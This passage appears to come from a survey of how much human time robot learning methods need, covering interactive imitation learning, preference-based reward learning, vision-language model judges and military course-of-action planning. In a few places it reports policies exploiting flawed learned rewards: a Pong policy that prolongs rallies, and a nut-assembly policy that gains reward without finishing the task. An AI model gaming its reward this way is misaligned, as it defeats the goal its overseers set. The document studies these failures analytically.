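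Ten people also tested ThriftyDAgger by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. With ThriftyDAgger, they did 58% better at their own task than with the next best method, and the robots did 80% better at theirs. They also switched between tasks less often and reported less frustration. This is good evidence that having robots request help can free people for other work, at least in a simulator, where a robot can fail without breaking anything.

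### Learning when a person would step in

A robot can be confident even when it is wrong. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated car whose policies agreed just before another car turned sharply in front of it. A measure of novelty also gave no warning. Later in training, the same measure triggered a request for help on a bend the car could already handle.

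AIM tries to predict when the person would intervene. It learns a score that is −1 for the person's action and +1 for a robot action that differs substantially from it. It also spreads these scores back to earlier states so that the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot asks when the score for its current action is higher than for 95% of its recent actions. As it learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions get a high score, so it asks less often. The person still has to watch the first one or two attempts in full, because AIM needs some real interventions to learn from.

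The table shows the results for the driving task. Each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. For HG-DAgger and PVP, in which the expert decides when to intervene, this total includes every step the expert watches. For the other three, it includes only the steps on which the expert acts.

| Method | Who starts interventions | Labels | Total steps driven | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
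| HG-DAgger | Person | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Person | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Robot | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert alone succeeded 84% of the time, so AIM came close to the best result that could be expected from copying. Whether AIM was more efficient than PVP depends on how effort is measured. PVP used about a fifth as many labels, but the expert had to watch 1,600 steps to find the 400 worth correcting. AIM took the same amount of the expert's attention, but almost all of it went to labeling. In a second task, finding a way through four rooms, AIM succeeded 63% of the time with about 400 labels, compared with 42% for ThriftyDAgger with 2,000.

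The experts were neural networks, which don't get tired or need time to work out what is happening when the robot asks for help. The comparison also leaves out the effort of switching, which can exceed the effort of steering if the robot asks for many short interventions.

### Asking after the attempt is over

A program can spare the expert from watching the robot or being interrupted by letting the robot finish and asking about selected moments later. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) presents a method called CRSAIL that does this. For each state the robot visited, CRSAIL measures the distance to the fifth-nearest state the expert has already labelled, and asks for a label if that distance exceeds a threshold.

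The program sets the threshold once, by running the first policy and ranking the distances of the states it visits. This borrows from conformal prediction, which can guarantee how often new cases will exceed such a threshold. The guarantee assumes that later states resemble the earlier ones, which stops being true as the robot learns, so here it is only a guide. In the main experiments, the threshold was low enough for the program to ask for labels on 93% to 95% of the first policy's states. It then asked less and less often as the labelled states filled in the gaps.

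The researchers compared CRSAIL with DAgger on three simulated tasks. The last two columns of the table convert the average label counts into human time at 0.8 seconds per label.

| Task | Labels, as a share of DAgger's | Labelling time, DAgger | Labelling time, CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 3.5 hours | 7 minutes |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 28.3% | 27 minutes | 8 minutes |
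| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 2.3 hours | 50 minutes |

Nearly all the policies reached at least 95% of the expert's score. ThriftyDAgger used fewer labels on the hopping task but reached that level less reliably. The totals leave out the 1,000 to 20,000 recorded steps that each program started with.

The experts were again trained policies, and a real person would probably need more time. The arm has seven joints, so a person would have to name seven commands for each state without feeling how the arm responds. The students in Laskey and colleagues' study did poorly at this kind of labelling. A familiar state can also need more labels if the task allows little room for error there. The researchers plan to account for this in later work.

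### What to count as effort

The number of labels measures how much data the program receives, but it is a poor measure of the person's time. The number of interventions is closer to what the person does, but it doesn't include how long each intervention lasts. The time under human control includes that length but not the time the person spends watching. The burden formula by Hoque and colleagues also omits watching time.

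Suppose a drone practises for an hour at 100 Hz and gets into difficulty 12 times. Each time, the pilot steers for 5 seconds. If the drone has to call the pilot, the pilot also loses 5 seconds switching. The last column is for a pilot who labels 200 selected states afterwards, at 0.8 seconds each.

| Measure | Pilot watches throughout | Drone calls the pilot | Pilot labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
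| Labels | 6,000 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Interventions | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Time steering or labelling | 1 minute | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Interruptions to other work | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total human time | 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

The first two columns are identical in labels, interventions and steering time, but total human time differs by a factor of 30. Total human time is therefore the best single measure for comparing how much human effort whole methods require. Interruptions should be counted separately, since 12 calls in an hour can disrupt other work for longer than the two minutes they take.

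Watching has a labelling load of 1 at any control frequency. One person would need about a year of full-time work to watch the G1 humanoid's training, compared with 41 years to label it. But one person can't properly watch many robots at once.

The 2 minutes in the middle column assume that the drone detects all 12 difficulties. If it detects nine out of ten, and its misses are independent, it has a 28% chance of detecting them all. It also has to call early enough. The switch takes 5 seconds, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 50 metres in that time, so it would need to predict trouble about 500 steps ahead. AIM's success rate in the driving task fell from 82% to 57% when the researchers removed the part that spreads warnings back to earlier states.

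If a missed request could destroy the drone or injure someone, a person has to watch anyway and the total returns to 60 minutes. Requests therefore save the most time where the machine can fail safely, such as in a simulator or on a well-designed robot. HIL-SERL's arms, for example, have a low-level controller that limits commands during delicate contact, so even random movements are reasonably safe.

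## Letting a learned model answer in the person's place

A machine can also save human time by learning to predict a person's answers. It asks the person some questions, trains a reward model on the answers, and uses that model to score everything else it does. It can then practise for millions of steps while the person answers a few hundred questions.

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this form of interactive IRL works with neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games.

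### From one comparison to a score for every step

Their system runs three processes side by side.

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning program adjusts it to collect more reward from the current reward model.
2. The system cuts short clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the policy continues training on the updated scores.

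The clips last 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) for the robots and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for the Atari games. The person can prefer either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system discards pairs marked "can't tell".

The reward model, r̂, gives every time step a number. To predict an answer, the system adds up the numbers in each clip and applies the noisily rational formula to the totals:

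P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / [exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)]

Training then adjusts the network so that the person's actual answers become more probable. Suppose the drone goes round a crowd in one clip and flies straight over it in the other. An untrained model might give both clips a total of zero, so P is 50%. If the person prefers the first clip, training raises the scores of its steps and lowers those of the steps in the second.

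One answer can't show which of the 150 steps in a 100 Hz clip mattered, but errors in crediting individual steps average out over many answers, as they do with late feedback in Deep TAMER. After enough comparisons, the network gives flying over people a low score, and it can do so for steps that no person has seen.

People sometimes press the wrong key. Under the formula alone, the chance that someone prefers a clip worth 10 points less is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake would badly distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which raises that chance to 5%.

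To choose its questions, the system trains three reward models on different samples of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person the pairs on which the three predictions disagree most. This takes much less computation than calculating the expected information gain, but it is cruder, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### What a few hundred answers achieved

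On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. At 3 to 5 seconds each, these take 35 to 58 minutes. Christiano and colleagues also ran the system with a computer that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the computer's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot, where they worked better.

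The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer computer-generated answers. The program trained on human answers never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the program played better with human answers than with the true reward, using the same learning method, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

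Each Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. People saw about 0.55% of those steps, in 5,500 pairs of clips. They spent roughly 5 hours labelling, a labelling load of about 0.005. Labelling every step at 0.8 seconds each would have taken 11,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about 36 dollars for labels, at the US minimum wage, and 25 dollars for computing, so using fewer labels would have saved little money.

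For most of these tasks, contractors followed written instructions. With the one-legged hopper, for example, they had to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. The experiments therefore show that the system can recover a stated goal from people's answers, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn goals nobody has put into words. Better evidence comes from behaviours with no existing reward formula, such as the backflips that the researchers themselves taught the hopper in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.

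The reward model can't learn about anything the clips don't show. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video.

### Why the answers have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time to see which mattered. Two of these tests, both of which used computer-generated answers, bear on the claim that fast controllers need too much human time.

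In one test on the robot tasks, the computer compared single frames instead of clips. Performance was much worse with the same number of comparisons. Matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons, though the researchers don't say how many. This fits the earlier calculation that a very short step contains little information.

Showing people single frames doesn't save much of their time either. The researchers found that people needed a while to understand what was happening in even a very short clip, and that judging time grew in proportion to length only for longer clips. They chose the shortest clip length at which judging time was proportional to length. A 1.5-second clip takes as long to judge with 1,500 steps as with 150, so a higher control frequency doesn't make the comparison slower.

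In the other test, the system collected all its comparisons at the start. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same rally repeated indefinitely. The early clips came from a policy that acted at random, so they probably contained many missed balls and few well-played points.

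A policy that copies a pilot can drift into unfamiliar states. A policy that maximises a learned reward can too, and its training also pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. The classifier that replaced the human overseers in Road Runner was also unreliable, even though it only had to block bad moves.

People therefore have to keep answering as the policy reaches new kinds of behaviour. But they can answer less and less often, since one comparison can correct the score for a whole class of situations. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After T steps of training, the rate of new comparisons had fallen to a fraction

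2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

of its initial value. This is a half after 2 million steps and a tenth after 18 million. The schedule was the researchers' choice, and a policy that suddenly found a new way to move would need more questions at that point.

### A planning program as the expert

A machine can also get its labels from another program that already does the task well. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) taught a one-fifth-scale car to drive around a dirt track at about 6 metres a second. The car set its steering and throttle 50 times a second, using one camera and wheel-speed sensors that together cost less than 500 dollars.

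The expert was a model-predictive controller, a program that planned two seconds ahead, carried out the first command of the plan, and then planned again at the next time step. Its satellite positioning and motion sensors, worth more than 6,000 dollars, let it work out a command for states that the cheaper sensors measured poorly.

The learner started with 3,000 labels from a minute of the expert's own driving. Three rounds of DAgger, in which the learner gradually took over more of the driving, added 3,000 labels each. The final policy completed all three of its one-minute test drives at the expert's speed. A policy trained on 12,000 labels from the expert's driving alone lasted 69% of the minute on average.

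A person taking 0.8 seconds per label could give the 9,000 DAgger labels in two hours, so human time was not the main obstacle. Like Kelly and colleagues, Pan and colleagues object to frame-by-frame human labels because drivers need feedback from the car.

The controller could name the right command only because the researchers had already defined what "right" meant. At every step it minimised a cost,

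c = α₁·c_pos + α₂·c_spd + α₃·c_slip + α₄·c_act

which penalises leaving the middle of the track, missing the target speed, slipping, and using large commands. The researchers set the four weights to 2.5, 1, 100 and 60 so that the controller would drive reasonably well. An IRL program that studied all 12,000 labels could at best recover these weights. It would learn nothing about what the researchers wanted beyond what they had already written down.

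The same limitation applies to the planning program that labelled Super Mario Bros. and to the trained networks that served as experts for Stagger, AIM and CRSAIL. Their labels are good evidence of how many exact answers a learner needs to copy a known behaviour. But a planner can't supply an answer that nobody has decided on, such as how close a drone may fly to a crowd.

A person could still share the work with a planner by comparing whole drives until a program had estimated the four weights, and leaving the fast steps to the controller.

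### Programs that step in for the operator

Other researchers have tried to replace the operator who watches a robot and takes over when it gets stuck. *UniIntervene*, from June 2026, trains one model to detect when the robot is stuck and another to steer it out.

The system first estimates the robot's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. It learns this from recorded attempts, on the assumption that progress rises steadily to 1 in a successful attempt and stays at 0 in a failed one. It then measures how far progress has recently fallen short of an expected rate:

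R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − ΔVᵢ), for i = 0 to 7

ΔVᵢ is the change in V that occurred i steps ago. R is positive if the robot has made no progress for eight steps, and larger if it has moved further from completing the task. The factor 1 − V lowers the risk score when the task is nearly complete. When the system intervenes, it finds a similar situation in a recorded attempt and steers the robot towards a better position reached later in that attempt.

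*UniIntervene++*, the successor from October 2026, chooses between three controllers:

- the policy that is being trained
- a controller that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, which combines ready-made movements and gripper actions into a plan for the task

The system learns which controller earns the most reward after a small deduction for using either kind of help. It also withholds help at regular intervals to test the policy alone.

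Both experiments used a real robot arm on five tasks. The June tasks were picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The October experiment replaced the eggplant and memory module tasks with moving a ring and inserting a USB plug.

| Experiment | Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Copying 20 demonstrations | 54% | None |
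| June | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| June | HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| June | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October | HIL-SERL | 84% | 54.0% |
| October | AutoSERL, guided by one demonstration | 74% | 14.3% |
| October | UniIntervene | 84% | 18.8% |
| October | UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

*UniIntervene* reports 57% fewer human interventions and 8.6% higher success than HIL-SERL. Both are relative changes. In absolute terms, the success rate is 7 percentage points higher. Each method made only 100 test attempts across the five tasks, so this increase could be due to chance.

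The reduction in human control is much larger, but the baseline is not very stable. When HIL-SERL learned to wipe the whiteboard, the operator controlled 30.5% of steps in June and 63.1% in October. The operators may have had different habits, or the set-up may have changed.

With *UniIntervene++*, human control fell to about 28 seconds per hour of robot time, or 0.8%, but the robot was under some form of intervention for 56% of its steps, nearly all of it automatic. When the researchers removed CodePolicy and allowed no human help, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Someone had to give the system workable movements for each task, and the 0.8% doesn't include that effort. Like the driving controller, CodePolicy helps with a task that its developers already know how to describe.

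In both systems, a person can still take over if the robot does something unsafe. If someone has to watch for that, the human time equals the full training time, which was 29 to 131 minutes per task with UniIntervene++.

### Vision-language models as judges

A robot that practises also needs an evaluation of each attempt. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can provide one from a video and a written instruction, without being trained on a particular person's answers.

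In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 examples from real robots. Each model scored the robot's attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the researchers compared its score with a human-checked score. The table gives the average error, in points, for some of the models.

| Model | All recordings | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
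| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL Instruct (3B) | 1.61 | 1.44 |

RoboArena contains real successes and failures that people graded. For the other recordings, the researchers created most of the failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. RoboArena is therefore the more realistic test, and GPT-5 was off by about one point there. Its error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across collections of recordings. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

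Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with three different judges. The policy initially succeeded in 5% of attempts at moving a toy monkey and 10% of attempts at opening a drawer.

| Judge | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With only 20 test attempts per figure, the gap between the person and RoboReward is uncertain, but Gemini was clearly a much worse judge than the person. Training lasted 6,000 steps and an attempt lasted at most 70, so if every attempt ran to the limit, the person gave about 86 verdicts per task. At 4 seconds each, those verdicts took about six minutes. The automatic judge therefore saved little time, although it would save more if hundreds of robots practised at once.

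A vision-language model also has no information about the task beyond the instruction and its general training. It may recognise an open drawer, but it has no information about how close a particular person wants a drone to fly to a crowd unless the instruction includes that. Paraphrasing the instruction can also change the score a model gives the same attempt, which is the subject of *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026). *Robometer* (2026) trains its reward model on comparisons between attempts as well as on progress scores. Those scores assume steady progress from the first frame to the last, so if a robot pauses halfway, its score still rises during the pause.

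A judge with a low average error can still often make the most harmful mistake, which is to label a failure as a success. Suppose a judge labels every success correctly but also labels 10% of failures as successes. If the robot succeeds in 5 attempts out of 100, the judge rewards those 5 and 9 or 10 failures, so roughly two-thirds of the rewards are false. Once the robot succeeds half the time, the false share falls to about 9%. The judge's rewards are therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the policy depends on them most.

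In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's judgments to assemble a nut collected more and more reward but never completed the task. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a better policy doesn't by itself show that the reward tracks progress faithfully.

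A stricter threshold can help. *VLAW* (2026) found that its model answered "yes" too often when giving a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%. This greatly reduced false successes on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand.

Forty checks can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a smaller one. Even if a judge correctly rejected 40 failures in a row, its true rate of false approvals could plausibly be as high as 7%. At that rate, more than half of the rewards would be false for a robot that succeeds 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, a person would have to check about 600 failures and find no false approvals. This would take 40 minutes at 4 seconds per check. As the policy changes, it will fail in new ways, and someone will have to check those too.

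## Military planning and other slow, high-level decisions

A commander who approves a plan for tomorrow's river crossing makes one decision that may govern what thousands of people do all day. A 100 Hz controller makes 8.6 million decisions in a day. Nobody can review all of those, but reviewing the plan is often already part of the commander's job.

### When feedback on every decision is reasonable

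It is reasonable to ask a person to judge every decision under five conditions:

- The decisions are few enough for the available people to get through.
- Each decision can wait while someone thinks about it.
- A bad decision costs far more than the time it takes to check.
- The reviewer can understand the options, for example as arrows on a map.
- Somebody would have to review the decision anyway.

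Suppose a planning program proposes 20 decisions a day and an officer spends 10 minutes on each. The work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the labelling load over a 24-hour day is 0.14. If the officer would have spent nine of those ten minutes reading the proposal anyway, recording a verdict and a reason adds only 20 minutes a day.

The stakes determine whether those minutes are worth spending. If the officer finds a serious flaw in one proposal out of 50, and each flaw would have taken the staff 25 hours to fix, the average review takes 10 minutes and saves 30 minutes of work.

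However, the program may learn little from the commander's answer even when the stakes are high. If two crossings look about equally dangerous, the commander's choice between them is close to random.

Civilian decisions can meet the same conditions. A hospital that schedules its operating theatres a week ahead makes few decisions, has time to think, and already has someone check the schedule. A disaster response team makes equally important decisions but may not have time to think.

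### A person picks the goal and a controller steers

Vehicles still need steering, even in a slow operation. In layered control, a person chooses a goal or approves a plan, and an automatic controller carries it out. Drone pilots already work this way when they pick a landing pad and let the onboard computer balance the drone.

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement in a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of two small robot boats. The simulator updated 10 times a second. The player pressed a key to give a boat one of seven instructions, such as "attack", "guard" or "retreat", and a ready-made controller steered the boat to follow that instruction until the player pressed another key.

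The researchers recorded 50 games against a computer opponent and trained two policies on them, using the same kind of neural network. One policy copied the player's instructions and won 99 of 100 games. The other copied the controller's low-level commands, such as "turn left at full speed", and won 2 of 100.

This is good evidence that high-level choices can be much easier to learn from, but the comparison doesn't measure labelling time. Both policies used the same play, which lasted at most 10 hours of game time. The first policy also had a large advantage because it could call on the seven behaviours that people had already programmed, while the second had to learn how to attack or guard from scratch.

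A layered system also leaves questions open below the level at which the person works. If a commander orders a boat to attack, the controller might steer it through an area full of swimmers, because the order doesn't cover how to treat them. The developers have to settle that separately, either with a fixed rule or by asking people to judge whole trips.

Real organisations have more than two levels. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, point out that research on layered learning typically studies only two, with people giving feedback at just one. In an army, feedback from division, brigade and company commanders would need to be compatible.

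### Where feedback fits in Army planning

The US Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process (MDMP). Army planners call a candidate plan a course of action. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual, lists seven steps in the process. The last column of the table suggests what a learning program could record at each step.

| Step | What people do | Feedback a program could record |
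|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The staff receive an order from a higher headquarters | The stated goal |
| Mission analysis | The staff work out tasks, facts and limits, and the commander gives guidance | Priorities and constraints |
| Course of action development | The staff draft candidate plans | Corrections to a draft |
| Course of action analysis | The staff play each plan through against likely enemy moves | The points at which a plan fails |
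| Course of action comparison | The staff weigh the plans against each other | Comparisons |
| Course of action approval | The commander picks, changes or rejects a plan | A choice from a set, or a correction |
| Orders production | The staff write the order | Final corrections |

An approval fits the noisily rational formula well because the options are explicit. Suppose a commander has three ways to cross a river. Using the northern bridge would take 10 hours with 6 vehicles lost, using the southern bridge would take 20 hours with 2 lost, and waiting for air support would take 40 hours with 1 lost. Candidate reward X deducts 0.1 points per hour and 0.5 per vehicle lost. Candidate reward Y deducts the same amount per hour but only 0.1 per vehicle lost.

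With β = 1, the commander picks the southern bridge with probability 0.63 if X is right and 0.34 if Y is right. If the program starts with X at 50%, one such choice raises it to 65%.

According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), which draws on observations of division headquarters during exercises, a properly manned planning team needs about two days to complete the whole process in large-scale combat operations (LSCO). Completing it every day is unrealistic, especially with several courses of action. Most of the 20 daily decisions in the earlier example would therefore have to be smaller adjustments to an existing plan.

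In wartime, the planning steps become a daily cycle of meetings. The commander approves courses of action and gives guidance at a plans update brief, and an assessment group reports how the current fight is changing the assumptions behind the next plan. A program could record these judgements without taking more of anyone's time. Separate labelling sessions would be harder to justify, because the Army's observers want units to make better use of existing meetings before adding more.

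Planners don't always carry out the usual review, though. The observers often saw them go straight from drafting a course of action to targeting, without wargaming it against the enemy. Kuczynski (2023) adds in *Military Decision-Making Process* that the process needs an involved commander and a staff who have practised it.

The timing of feedback matters too. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff don't know the planning steps well, early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues. For example, if the staff wrongly assume during mission analysis that a bridge can carry tanks, all three courses of action may depend on that bridge. The commander's choice among them won't reveal the mistake, so a program also needs feedback earlier in planning.

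### Learning a reward from a commander's choices

The clearest use of IRL in this field is the scheduling program in Michini and How's *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations*. The program had to decide when each aircraft would launch and land while catapults and the landing strip broke down at random. Michini and How wanted its schedules to resemble an experienced operator's.

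The model tracked each aircraft's location, fuel level and priority, and whether the equipment worked. These variables give about 4 billion possible states with four aircraft and 6 × 10¹⁷ with eight. The reward had only 24 features, such as the number of aircraft in the air with a given amount of fuel, so the program had 24 weights to learn.

The "expert" was the author, who recorded 10 trials in a "safe" style and 10 in a "risky" style. In the safe trials he refuelled every aircraft before launch and gave priority aircraft their turn. In the risky trials he launched aircraft before refuelling them and paid little attention to priority.

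The game recorded the state 10 times a second. A mission with four aircraft took roughly 2,200 to 3,200 recorded steps, or about four to five minutes, but needed only about 20 moves if nothing went wrong. Ten trials therefore took less than an hour.

IRL produced a different reward from each style. With four aircraft, the learned policies closely matched the corresponding demonstrations in mission time, fuel, crashes and treatment of priority aircraft. The safe policy landed the priority aircraft first almost every time, and the risky one about half the time. When the landing strip failed three times as often, the risky policy lost far more aircraft because they ran out of fuel while waiting to land.

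The match was weaker with eight aircraft. Michini and How suspect that their method for finding a policy was too approximate for such a large problem. More demonstrations wouldn't fix that, so here too computation probably limited the result more than human time did. The experiment is solid evidence that IRL can recover a deliberate playing style from little data, but it doesn't show that the program can learn how real deck crews make decisions.

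The finished planner also accepts feedback. An operator can mark aircraft as priorities or suggest a landing order, and the program produces a new schedule, typically in under five seconds for ten aircraft or fewer. This feedback changes the schedule but not the reward, so the program won't learn to make a correction unprompted, even if an operator makes it repeatedly.

Russell, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing a Commander's decision making style*, applied IRL to an online naval warfare game. They modelled a commander's focus and beliefs as a series of mental states, and used the commander's past choices to compute a reward for each action. They used these rewards to compare rational, intuitive and spontaneous styles of command, and to recommend what the same commander would probably have done. Such recommendations can save time, but can also repeat the commander's usual mistakes.

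IRL can also infer an opponent's strategy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes 36 simulated battles in which a computer-controlled side assaulted, flanked or fell back. The researchers recorded positions and health every three seconds and found that the learned rewards could help identify the strategy. No human commander took part, and the researchers had chosen three clearly different strategies in advance. Real commanders may mix strategies or change their minds during a battle.

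### Revising a plan without learning a reward

A commander can also correct a plan in words. In *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a language model drafts courses of action within seconds. The prompt contains the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit and excerpts from military doctrine. The user sees the plan as arrows on a map with a short explanation, types a comment, and receives a revised version.

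They tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The friendly side had 16 units and had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. It earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge.

In the test, each plan received the same two scripted comments instead of live feedback from a commander. The first was an instruction for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second was an instruction to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges and split most of the other units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery position.

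The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Feedback raised the average score and made scores less variable. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who played 15 times.

The comparison is less precise than the 50 simulations per version would imply, because the game is mostly deterministic and so most of the variation came from five plans. The scripted comments also contained good tactical advice, so the higher scores partly reflect that advice. The experiment shows that the language model could follow specific instructions, but not that commanders would give equally useful ones under pressure.

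COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert and the earlier AI methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit one command at the start, while the others could issue new commands throughout the battle. Using a single plan saved human review time but may have increased its losses.

The table compares the systems by what they learned and what later feedback could change.

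| Work | Source of behaviour or feedback | Learned a reward? | What later feedback changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michini and How | 20 games by one author | Yes | The schedule only |
| Russell and colleagues | A commander's past choices in a naval game | Yes | No separate feedback stage |
| Rucker and colleagues | 36 computer-controlled battles | Yes | No feedback stage |
| Crowley and colleagues | 50 games against a computer | Yes | No feedback stage |
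| Goecks and Waytowich | Two scripted comments per plan | No | The plan only |

Crowley and colleagues' reward needed almost no extra human work. They had the copied policy play games in which it chose between 50% and 100% of its actions at random, and assumed that more randomness meant worse play. They discarded pairs of games where the score contradicted this and trained the reward on the rest, with about 256,000 pairs in the training and validation data. Ranking that many pairs by hand would take about 284 hours at 4 seconds each. But the method relied on a known score, so it couldn't reveal anything a commander wanted beyond winning. The boats ran the copied policy, and the researchers left training a new policy on the reward for later.

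An interactive IRL system for planning would need to combine the carrier planner's use of IRL with COA-GPT's use of feedback, since neither system had both. If a commander repeatedly moved units out of artillery range, the system would give more weight to avoiding artillery in its next plan. Madison and colleagues propose research in this direction, with commanders giving instructions, demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as the situation requires. Open problems they list include how to combine these forms of feedback and how to use them to infer what people want from a long plan.

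### Few decisions give few data

A low decision rate keeps the daily workload small but also slows learning. In the river example, a program needs five approvals of the southern bridge in a row to become 95% confident in reward X. If each approval follows a two-day planning process, the five approvals take ten days and rule out only one rival reward.

Learning more complicated rewards takes far more answers. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons, which took about an hour. At 20 planning decisions a day, 700 comparisons would take 117 hours of an officer's time over 35 days. The 160 demonstrations in the earlier drone example took a pilot under three hours, but 160 complete planning processes would take 320 days, and the enemy, the equipment and the commander may all have changed by then.

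But a planner doesn't have to learn everything from approvals. Michini and How needed only ten short games for each style because they already had a model of the deck and a list of 24 relevant features. COA-GPT started with written doctrine, so it could produce a plan before receiving any feedback. Exercises could supply more decisions than real operations, and an active IRL program could use them to direct its queries to the trade-offs with the most uncertain estimates.

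The commander's review is also worthwhile even if the program learns nothing from it, because moving a unit out of danger improves the current plan. In fast control, a label on a single step usually arrives too late to improve that step.

### One outcome rarely settles which plan was better

A commander who chooses among three plans carries out only one of them, once, whereas a robot can attempt the same task hundreds of times. Nobody learns how the two rejected plans would have turned out, and even if the chosen plan succeeded, it may have done so by luck.

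Suppose one plan works 70% of the time and another 50%. A statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 37 executions of the better plan to show that it beats 50%, and no real battle is repeated that many times.

The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers, contrasts seeing a bomb destroy a bridge, where the cause is plain, with seeing changes in what people think or do, where it's easy to draw the wrong conclusion about the cause. The guide also describes a good plan as one that helps people respond well to unexpected events, and the final result is a poor measure of that.

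IRL can avoid part of this difficulty because it can learn from judgements without observing outcomes. A commander can say which of three plans is best before anyone moves. But that judgement depends on the commander's predictions as well as preferences. If a commander picks the northern bridge because of a mistaken report that it is undefended, the program may infer that the commander doesn't mind losing vehicles.

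A written reason helps separate the commander's beliefs from the commander's priorities. If the commander notes "northern bridge undefended", the program can evaluate the plan under that belief without changing the weight on vehicles. The staff guide already tells planners to record the assumptions and reasoning behind a plan, but there the purpose is to help them choose suitable measures of progress.

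After-action reviews are another source of feedback. Participants discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what went right or wrong, and what they would do differently. Their answers to the last question are opinions about alternatives that nobody tried, but the participants now know much more than they did when they planned the operation.

Simulation can repeat a battle as often as necessary to compare plans under different kinds of bad luck, as long as the simulator includes them. The StarCraft battles in the COA-GPT test varied so little that ten runs of a plan gave almost no information about its chances with worse luck.

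### Whose reward the program learns

Two competent commanders can want different things from the same operation, which is a problem for IRL if their demonstrations are pooled. The carrier experiment illustrates this, although one person gave both the safe and the risky demonstrations. The refuelling feature averaged 0.316 in the safe demonstrations and 0.192 in the risky ones. A program given equal numbers of both would be fitted to the average, 0.254. The resulting policy might refuel some aircraft and not others, which matches neither style and may be worse than either.

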